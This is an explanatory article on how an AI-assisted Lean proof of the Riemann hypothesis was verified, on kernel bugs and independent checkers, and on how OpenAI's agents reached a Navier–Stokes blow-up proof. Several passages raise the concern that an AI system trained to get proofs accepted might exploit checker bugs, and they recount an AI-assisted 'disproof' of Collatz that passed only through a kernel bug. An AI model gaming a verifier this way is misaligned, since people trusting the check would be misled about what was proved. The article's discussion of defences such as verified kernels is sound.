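Lean is a proof assistant, a system for writing and checking formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that Leonardo de Moura introduced it at Microsoft in 2013 and that it is the most popular of many such systems among mathematicians. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis only in Lean, so the case for believing it depends on what it means for a proof to pass Lean's check.

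### A small proof, step by step

Here is the earlier proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number, written in Lean:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : ℤ) :
    ∃ k : ℤ, (2 * a + 1) + (2 * b + 1) = 2 * k :=
  ⟨a + b + 1, by ring⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that for any whole numbers $a$ and $b$, there is a whole number $k$ for which $(2a+1)+(2b+1)=2k$. The last line is the proof. It sets $k$ to $a+b+1$ and uses `ring`, a program in Mathlib that expands brackets and collects terms, to do the algebra.

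In Lean, tactics such as `ring` are programs that produce detailed proofs made of elementary steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each proof. In Lean's logic every statement is a "type", and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". The kernel works out the type of the expression it receives and compares it with the statement. If a fault in `ring` produced a wrong step, the kernel should reject the proof. So nobody has to trust the tactic, or the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

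Every proof also starts from some axioms. Lean has three standard ones beyond its basic rules:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- If there are objects of some kind, a proof may pick one, even without a recipe for finding it.
- A proof may treat equivalent objects as a single object, as people do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

Anyone can add more axioms to a Lean file. A file could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on the rest. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list shows both added axioms and any use of `sorry`.

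Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner as some reassurance that the logic itself contains no contradiction. Ordinary set theory can be translated into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory can be translated back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so they take on little additional risk by trusting the type theory.

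Few research proofs could start from the axioms alone. A new proof in Lean can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason to use Lean instead of another system.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs by hand into formal languages that a computer can check. For Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, this took about twenty years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. No person has read most of that code, which changes what checking a proof involves.

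### Four questions to ask first

On 12 November 2026, eight days before the Riemann announcement, Kevin Buzzard published a guide to claims that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. The guide, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), named after his blog, has four questions:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the one in ordinary mathematical language?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes all of it without errors?
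3. Does the code prove that very statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

For a proof that a colleague wrote in good faith, a glance at Lean's own check marks usually settles the last three. AI-written proofs need more care. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends its strictest checks for both. Even without any intent to deceive, a system trained to get its proofs accepted may find a way to do so without proving the theorem.

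### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ are natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile.

This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. Mistakes are dangerous when they make a theorem easier to prove. For example, an early formal version of the Hodge conjecture covered only shapes with no points.

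A short statement can also depend on many definitions. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom had just announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

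Buzzard thinks the best evidence for those definitions is that the proof succeeded. If a definition had accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that was accidentally too broad would pass this test, so the definitions still need to be read. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven Lean experts, warns that a rush to formalise everything would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. Bad definitions are an obvious way this could happen, because later proofs build on them.

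Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38, or one in eight, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisation was finished. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

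The written proof can also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up does not correspond to the proof in its paper. An AI system translating a paper into Lean can change the argument without flagging it until it compiles, and the compiled proof then gives no assurance that the original is correct. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any ordinary computational problem, and even harder than telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

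Their warning matters more to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse its steps than to those who only want to know whether the theorem is true. If the formal statement is right and the formal proof is valid, the theorem holds, whatever errors the prose contains. The general result is about arbitrary texts, and it doesn't stop a competent person from understanding a particular statement.

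The Riemann hypothesis is about as favourable a case as one could hope for. There was no written proof to mistranslate, and the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. In ordinary notation, with $\mathbb{C}$ for the complex numbers and $\mathbb{N}$ for the natural numbers, it is:

$$\text{for every } s \in \mathbb{C}: \text{ if } \zeta(s)=0,\ s \neq 1,\ \text{and } s \neq -2(n+1) \text{ for every } n \in \mathbb{N},\ \text{ then } \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

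The condition with $n$ excludes the trivial zeros $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, starting from $n=0$. The zeta function goes to infinity at $s=1$, but functions in Lean must have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns it a conventional value there. The condition $s\neq 1$ excludes that point as a precaution.

### Compiling 17 million lines

Compiling a small proof is routine, but compiling a large one can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because code from an unknown source could in principle delete his files.

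The Riemann proof was even larger, at about 17 million lines in 175,187 Lean files. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all of them without an error by the afternoon of 20 November, the day of the release. He also checked the axioms behind the archive's five headline theorems, which are the Riemann hypothesis and four related results, including the analogous statement for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. All five depend only on the three standard axioms.

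Even when a proof passes the check, a theorem named "Riemann hypothesis" might not be the Riemann hypothesis. The code could have changed the meaning of a symbol somewhere in its 17 million lines, so that the final line looked right but meant something trivial. Reading every file to rule this out would take years.

A tool called Comparator avoids this problem. Somebody first writes a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and contains the five statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Comparator then checks that the theorems in the submitted archive, and the definitions they depend on, match those in the challenge. People therefore only have to trust the challenge and Mathlib. Sutherland compared the 8,322 Mathlib files on his machine byte for byte with the official copies to rule out a substituted definition of the zeta function.

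An independent tool that does the same job as Comparator confirmed all five matches that evening, and Comparator finished its own full run later. At that point the proof could be wrong only if the programs that had accepted it were faulty.

### Bugs in the kernel

Everything in Lean depends on the kernel, which is software and can have bugs. In the summer of 2026 people found several.

The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Any statement follows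 from a contradiction, so someone could have used the same kernel bug to "prove" or "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

More worryingly, nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted the false proof. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof happened to get past both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report about Lean's kernel, so only an outdated copy accepted the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

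Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared using such checkers to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He also thinks Lean's kernel has to do too much, which leaves more room for bugs, though he admits that Isabelle has had such bugs too.

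Evidence against part of this emerged two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them, according to de Moura. Nobody had run into these mistakes while trying to prove a theorem, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses. Paulson's complaint about the kernel's size still stands, and Lean's developers have since started to simplify the kernel.

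*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes two ways AI made the problem more urgent. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, a Lean developer, had not seen any system do this without being asked, but it would be better not to rely on that when a proof is too long to read.

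His answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a faithful interpretation in ordinary set theory. It therefore can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

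The correctness proof covers con-leche's checking method as written, but a fault in the compiler that turns it into a running program could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two compilers are unlikely to share the same fault. There is also some circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. This would matter only if the official kernel had an undiscovered bug and the correctness proof depended on it, which seems far-fetched.

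### The verdict on the Riemann proof

The checkers worked from an export of the proof, the 61.6-billion-byte file, which contains no code that could run and interfere with them. Con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. A third checker, lean4lean, went through the compiled modules one at a time and stopped on five of them when it reached its default step limit. Those five passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time returned no verdict because they did not yet support one of the constructions in the proof, though a newer version of con-leche did.

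On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library, jointly published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof and went through Buzzard's questions one by one. The formal statement of the hypothesis is Mathlib's own, and two tools had confirmed that the proved theorem matches it. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

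Claude helped with the proof, wrote con-leche, and also ran the checks, which could give a sceptic grounds for doubt. Sutherland used Anthropic's Claude Code for his checks, and Rubinstein (2026) used it to repeat the main ones at the University of Waterloo, as described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. But Chris Bailey wrote nanoda years before this proof existed, and the official kernel is older still. The logs and files are public, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the export. A wrong proof would have to get past several unrelated programs, which had just been through a summer of intensive bug-hunting.

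Few proofs written by people have had a comparable test. When Hales submitted his original proof of the Kepler conjecture to a journal in 1998, the referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, so he set out to produce a formal proof.

### Correct, but not yet understood

None of these checks required anyone to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge himself hadn't mastered all of the argument when he released it. He wrote that an exposition in ordinary language had reached more than 250,000 pages, and that it would be inappropriate to post such a "massive unreadable travesty". A few days later he admitted that the number was a joke, and that he had made the document as long as possible because he found big numbers funny. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts its real length at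 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages a day. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (自由時報, 2026) reports that he apologised but stood by the result.

The length of the Lean proof was mostly unnecessary too. Volunteers found that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the code, while the rest builds tools it needs, many of them established theories missing from Mathlib. Automatically removing unused code saved only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that it has about 76,000 lines, down from 17.4 million. An ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Rubinstein confirmed that the five statements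 are identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted the new proof.

The size of a formal proof is a poor guide to its depth or difficulty. The rewrite is about 3% of the length of Mathlib, and a group of specialists could conceivably read it. Sernau and colleagues wrote it to be as short as possible. They also posted a more readable edition with a clearer structure and about 300,000 lines of code, plus explanations for human readers.

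People have begun to work out the argument in ordinary mathematics. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into fourteen components and locates the difficulty in a single estimate about sums over primes, from which the Riemann hypothesis follows by more familiar methods. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the crucial inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

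On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which claimed to prove the same generalised hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems in the draft, which they had found with the help of AI models. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists both events in a digest of that week's news. Mathematicians could read Masullo's proof but couldn't yet rely on it, whereas they could rely on Alpöge's proof before they could read it.

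### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

The Clay prize rules, in their 2018 version, ask for more than a correct proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only after these steps:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes it. The journal must have named editors and a process in which experts in the field review the paper.
2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine the solution rigorously.
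3. The solution achieves general acceptance among mathematicians around the world.

The institute then decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If it does, a committee of at least three people, including two or more experts on the problem, examines it and reports back. The institute does not accept direct submissions.

An archive of Lean code on a personal website is not a refereed publication, so the release of 20 November did not start the two-year waiting period. Even if a journal published a full account in the middle of 2027, the institute could not award the prize before the middle of 2029. The institute can relax its conditions on the journal, but not the two-year wait.

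The rules also leave open who should be paid. The institute can award the prize to one person, or to several solvers or their heirs, and it must consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. If it can't settle the attribution, it may award nothing. The drafters presumably did not consider a solver whose main collaborator was an AI model.

In September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that it hoped for "waves of new human understanding" as people analysed the work, and that its process was "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, two weeks after the Riemann proof, it acknowledged that its rules dated from a time when formal verification was much less developed. It said that their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", were still valid. It expected the path from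 a verified proof to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

This wording assumes that mathematicians accept a proof because they understand it. For most of history, the only way to check a long proof was to follow it. But the Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the Riemann proof within a day without claiming to understand it. Konstantin Kakaes, a journalist at Quanta Magazine, predicted on the day of the release that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians in general would probably do the same. The institute may therefore have to decide whether general acceptance counts when it comes from machine checks.

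### Which standard to use for what

Correctness is the standard that matters for judging what an AI system can do, provided that someone has answered all four of Buzzard's questions. A valid proof shows that the system was able to help produce it, whether or not anyone has understood the result. Waiting for the Clay process would add little, because its verdict would be unlikely to differ from the checkers' result in November 2026. The verdict would also come too late to assess a current model, since Anthropic would have replaced this one several times by 2029.

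One could fairly object that this standard is too low, because a good mathematician can explain a proof as well as find it, and a system that produces millions of lines with almost no comments has shown only that it can find one. That is a reason to measure explanation separately, for instance by testing whether number theorists can use an AI-written account to prove something new, but not a reason to doubt the proof. Rubinstein's guide suggests that in November AI systems were better at proving than at explaining, though this is weak evidence, since the 265-page version appeared just two days after the announcement.

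A pass from Lean also leaves out much of the information needed to judge an AI's capability. The kernel gives the same result whether a person supplied all the ideas or none, and whether the proof was the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. That information has to come from records of how the work was done.

It makes sense for the prize to require more than a computer check. The institute set up the prizes partly to encourage new structures and methods, and a proof that nobody has understood does not yet serve that purpose. The two-year wait now seems longer than needed to catch errors in a proof like this one, but it is still a reasonable time for people to learn what is in it.

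The wait is also more useful for some problems than for others. For the Riemann hypothesis, hardly anyone doubts that the formal statement is right. For Yang–Mills, experts had to strengthen the tests before passing them showed what people hoped it would. For Navier–Stokes, experts disagree about whether blow-up under an outside force is the answer they wanted. In those two cases it is unclear whether the theorem is the one people cared about, and running another checker would not help answer that.

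## How AI found the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

OpenAI published figures for its Navier–Stokes run, such as the number of hours and messages, but little about how the ideas developed. Alpöge described the ideas behind the Riemann proof and when they came, but gave no figures for the computing involved.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid of constant density. If $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point and $p$ is the pressure, then

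$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side contains the effects of viscosity, pressure and an outside force $f$. Viscosity evens out differences in speed between neighbouring regions. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Without the viscosity term, these become the Euler equations, which mathematicians often study first. A flow is "unforced" when $f$ is zero.

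Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but not that these solutions stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow in which a smooth force drives the fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. This flow settled versions (C) and (D) of the official problem.

The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Because its core shrinks as it speeds up, the speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite. For example, a ball of fluid of radius $r$ moving at speed $1/r$ has energy proportional to $r^3 \times 1/r^2 = r$. If the radius shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the speed rises by that factor and the energy falls by it.

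The difficult part was keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for $f$, but the resulting force usually becomes infinite too, and it is unsurprising that an infinite force can produce an infinite speed. OpenAI's system had to find a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

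### From 100 agents to 10,000

OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and had not released it. The company describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try the new model on all six open ones and a few other important problems.

They ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. Groups got different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups were asked to prove that unforced flows stay smooth, as in (A) and (B), and others to find a flow that breaks down under a force, as in (C) and (D).

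The agents also had easier problems to try, including whether an unforced flow can blow up under the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours, which surprised OpenAI. The resulting paper, *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, constructs a smooth starting flow, confined to a bounded region, that breaks down in finite time.

OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 agents found the proof. The Euler work had taken 50 of those hours, so the agents had its solution for at most about 38. GPT-6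 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

For Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 100 billion words, which would take a person about 760 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The Next Web reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

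OpenAI's account mentions no mathematical ideas from its staff. But the staff chose the problems, recognized that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising one, and guided the successful group with ideas from other groups. This work takes judgement and is much like leading a large research team. The run is therefore good evidence of what the model could do under experienced direction, but weaker evidence of what it would have done with only the problem statement.

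### The five problems it did not solve

Companies usually announce the problems their systems solve and leave out the failed attempts. OpenAI reported trying all six open Millennium problems, so we know the same effort failed on the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer, Hodge and Yang–Mills.

The system solved one of the six Millennium problems it attempted, but 17% is a misleading solve rate because the six did not get equal effort. OpenAI took agents off the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so those problems got less time and probably far fewer agents. Navier–Stokes took 43% of the about 300 billion tokens the system produced across everything it tried. The rest went to the other five Millennium problems, the easier problems, and the "few other" important ones, which OpenAI did not list.

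The failures do show that the model could not solve just any famous problem within a few days. Navier–Stokes was the one where it happened to make progress, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would do on a famous problem picked at random. The failures were also soon out of date. By the end of November, a different company's model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's AI had completed the construction half of the Yang–Mills problem.

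Some attempts on Navier–Stokes itself also failed. No group proved (A) or (B), but the agents may not have been at fault. If the result Buckmaster and Alpöge announced in November is correct, some of those groups were trying to prove a false statement.

### The earlier work and the dispute

OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were collaborating privately. They had proved that blow-up can happen under a smooth force in three simpler models of fluids: the Euler equations, a model of fluid seeping through a porous material, and the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid whose temperature varies from place to place. These results did not solve a Millennium problem. *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* shows that the temperature stays bounded while the rate at which it changes from point to point becomes infinite.

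Alpöge and Buckmaster's approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing flows that blow up under a force. Tao (2026) explains that the method adds small, fine ripples to an existing flow. The larger flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, while the ripples hardly affect the larger flow. Once the ripples are strong enough, they dominate the flow, and the process repeats with finer ripples. Alpöge and Buckmaster made the method work with a smooth force, whereas Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rough one.

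Buckmaster credited this approach to Martínez-Zoroa, not to himself, Alpöge or an AI model, and said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for it. By Buckmaster's account, progress was slow for most of a year. The Boussinesq and Euler results came on 15 August, with a great deal of help from AI models, and Lean confirmed them a week later. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof the most horrendous he had ever read. He and Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex.

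On 6 September, OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model had proved blow-up for Navier–Stokes under a smooth force. This alarmed him, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route and didn't think a model would find it within days from the problem statement. He says OpenAI first told him that the model had simply received the statement, and that he learned only during the calls that a team had worked on the problem, had started with easier ones and had used enormous computing power. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

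Buckmaster also described pressure over authorship and whether he would speak publicly. He and Alpöge released their results early, and OpenAI announced its own hours later. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

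OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. It acknowledged that the pair had been first to prove blow-up for the Euler equations under a force, and pointed out that its own Euler result needed no force.

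That difference is fairly strong evidence against simple copying, because the pair did not have an unforced result in September. The choice of a forced flow for Navier–Stokes is less suspicious than it first seems, since the official problem includes forced versions, (C) and (D), and OpenAI had assigned groups to every version. The section headings of its Euler paper resemble the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, in which a localised oscillation grows and the construction is repeated at successive scales. But their papers were public, and the agents could have read them in their copy of the internet.

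None of this excludes a subtler influence through training, which only OpenAI could investigate. Even if there was some, the model still had to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes, which the pair had not done. Nobody disputes that the rumour made OpenAI think such problems might be within reach and prompted the effort.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider worry about whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. Another complaint was that the Navier–Stokes paper lists "OPENAI" as its only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by a Belgian researcher, argues that this makes it impossible to tell what came from earlier mathematicians, the company's staff and the agents.

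### Blow-up without an outside force

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster followed up with results for unforced flows, the version many mathematicians had wanted. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes two results, both made with heavy use of AI. One is a readable proof, written with Matei Coiculescu, that unforced flows can blow up under the Euler equations, which OpenAI's agents had also shown in September. The other is the proof that unforced flows can blow up under the Navier–Stokes equations.

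The Navier–Stokes proof uses a flow that is "discretely self-similar", meaning that it keeps repeating the same pattern on a smaller scale. Suppose each repetition is half the size of the last. The equations then require it to be twice as fast and to take a quarter of the time. If the first repetition takes one second, all of them together take

$$1 + \frac14 + \frac1{16} + \cdots = \frac43 \text{ seconds}$$

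The speed can therefore double infinitely many times in 1⅓ seconds. To find such a flow, the pair first computed an approximate one numerically, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

That argument works only if the errors in the approximation are provably small, so the calculation that the pair had not released is essential evidence. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, describes its absence as a hole at the centre of the 79-page paper. Tao notes that there is a Lean formalisation and that the general strategy is clear, and experts had expected that this strategy might work. These are good reasons to take the result seriously, but outsiders cannot check all of it without the calculation.

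### Earlier attempts on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, a number theorist and junior fellow at Harvard, had already used Claude to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known, decades-old question about polynomial maps. On 19 July, he had Claude Fable 5 work on the problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the model found a disproof, which several independent mathematicians then verified.

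In August, Anthropic disclosed a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner had given the problem to an unreleased version of Claude and guided its work. According to Anthropic, Claude could not prove the hypothesis but found a new related result. The paper on that result (Claude, 2026) lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, while Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the result and put it in context. Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before.

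Three months later it was solved. The starting point was a result from a rival company.

### Stepanov's method

Mathematicians had long ago proved a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which a prime $p$ is fixed and only remainders after division by $p$ matter. It implies, for example, that when $y^2 = x^3 + x + 1$ is solved using these remainders, the number of solutions differs from $p$ by at most $2\sqrt{p}$. For $p=5$, there are 8 solutions, which is 3 more than $p$ and within the limit of about 4.47.

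Stepanov found an elementary way to prove bounds of this kind. The trick is to construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and not just once. For example, $(x-2)^3$ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at $x=2$, because the polynomial and its first two derivatives are all zero there. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it has a zero of multiplicity $m$ at each of $N$ points, then

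$$N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

Suppose there are really 100 points, and someone constructs a polynomial of degree 1,050 with a zero of multiplicity 10 at each. The bound is then 1,050/10 = 105. The degree is 50 higher than necessary, but dividing by 10 reduces the error to 5. A high multiplicity makes the bound sharp, and Stepanov's method uses a multiplicity of roughly $\sqrt{p}$.

The original Riemann hypothesis concerns ordinary whole numbers, where this doesn't work directly. Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a number such as 12. Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for the derivative.

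The proof uses a long chain of theta lifts in place of a zero of high multiplicity. A theta function is an infinite sum with a great deal of hidden symmetry, such as $1 + 2x + 2x^4 + 2x^9 + \cdots$, where the exponents are the square numbers. A theta lift uses such a function to turn one automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, into another in a different setting. Each lift in the chain acts like one more unit of multiplicity.

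The quantity they had to bound is a way of counting primes. For each prime $p$, add $\ln p$ once for every power of $p$ up to $X$. For $X = 10$, the powers of 2 are 2, 4 and 8, the powers of 3 are 3 and 9, and 5 and 7 appear once each, so the total is

$$3\ln 2 + 2\ln 3 + \ln 5 + \ln 7 = \ln 2520 \approx 7.83$$

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to this total always staying within about $\sqrt{X}$ of $X$, apart from logarithmic factors. The crucial inequality in Rubinstein's guide is an upper bound on a weighted version of this sum, and Stepanov's method also gives an upper bound. Claude suggested that the chain should have about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, which is about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this one suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he added that in hindsight it could hardly have been anything else.

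### Forty-one days

Alpöge's announcement included a rough timeline, which Claude had put together by searching back through the work. The main dates were these:

- 6 October: OpenAI released over 700 mathematics papers. One contained an argument that Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's method without multiplicity.
- 9 October: He and Claude looked at a special type of elliptic curve, on which certain numbers built from repeated derivatives are divisible by high powers of many primes.
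- 19 October: They were working with an identity that gave a new and much simpler proof of the finite version of the hypothesis, using little more than the sign of each side.
- 20 October: They settled on the sum over prime powers as the quantity to bound.
- 16 November: They had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the first and last of these dates, which are 41 days apart. The turning point in between was finding a way to get multiplicity two. One theta lift gave this, and more lifts could then give higher multiplicities.

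The OpenAI papers therefore contributed to Anthropic's success. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, called their release a watershed in the history of mathematics, although he thought they were "atrociously written" and some were wrong. The papers were still useful to a reader who recognised what was in them.

The Dirichlet L-functions that the proof also covers follow primes according to their remainders. One of them is

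$$L(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} - \frac{1}{7^s} + \cdots$$

The sign is plus for numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and minus for those that leave remainder 3. Up to 100, there are 11 primes of the first kind and 13 of the second. Under the generalised hypothesis, all the non-trivial zeros of these functions lie on the same vertical line as those of the zeta function, so the two kinds of prime stay nearly equal in number however far one counts. Alpöge expected the method to eventually cover the extended Riemann hypothesis, a further generalisation, but did not claim to have proved it.

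### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. He says he combined two quite different ideas from the simpler setting and guided the work to the corresponding case for whole numbers. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested the length of the chain and did much of the technical work, some of it in areas where he has little expertise.

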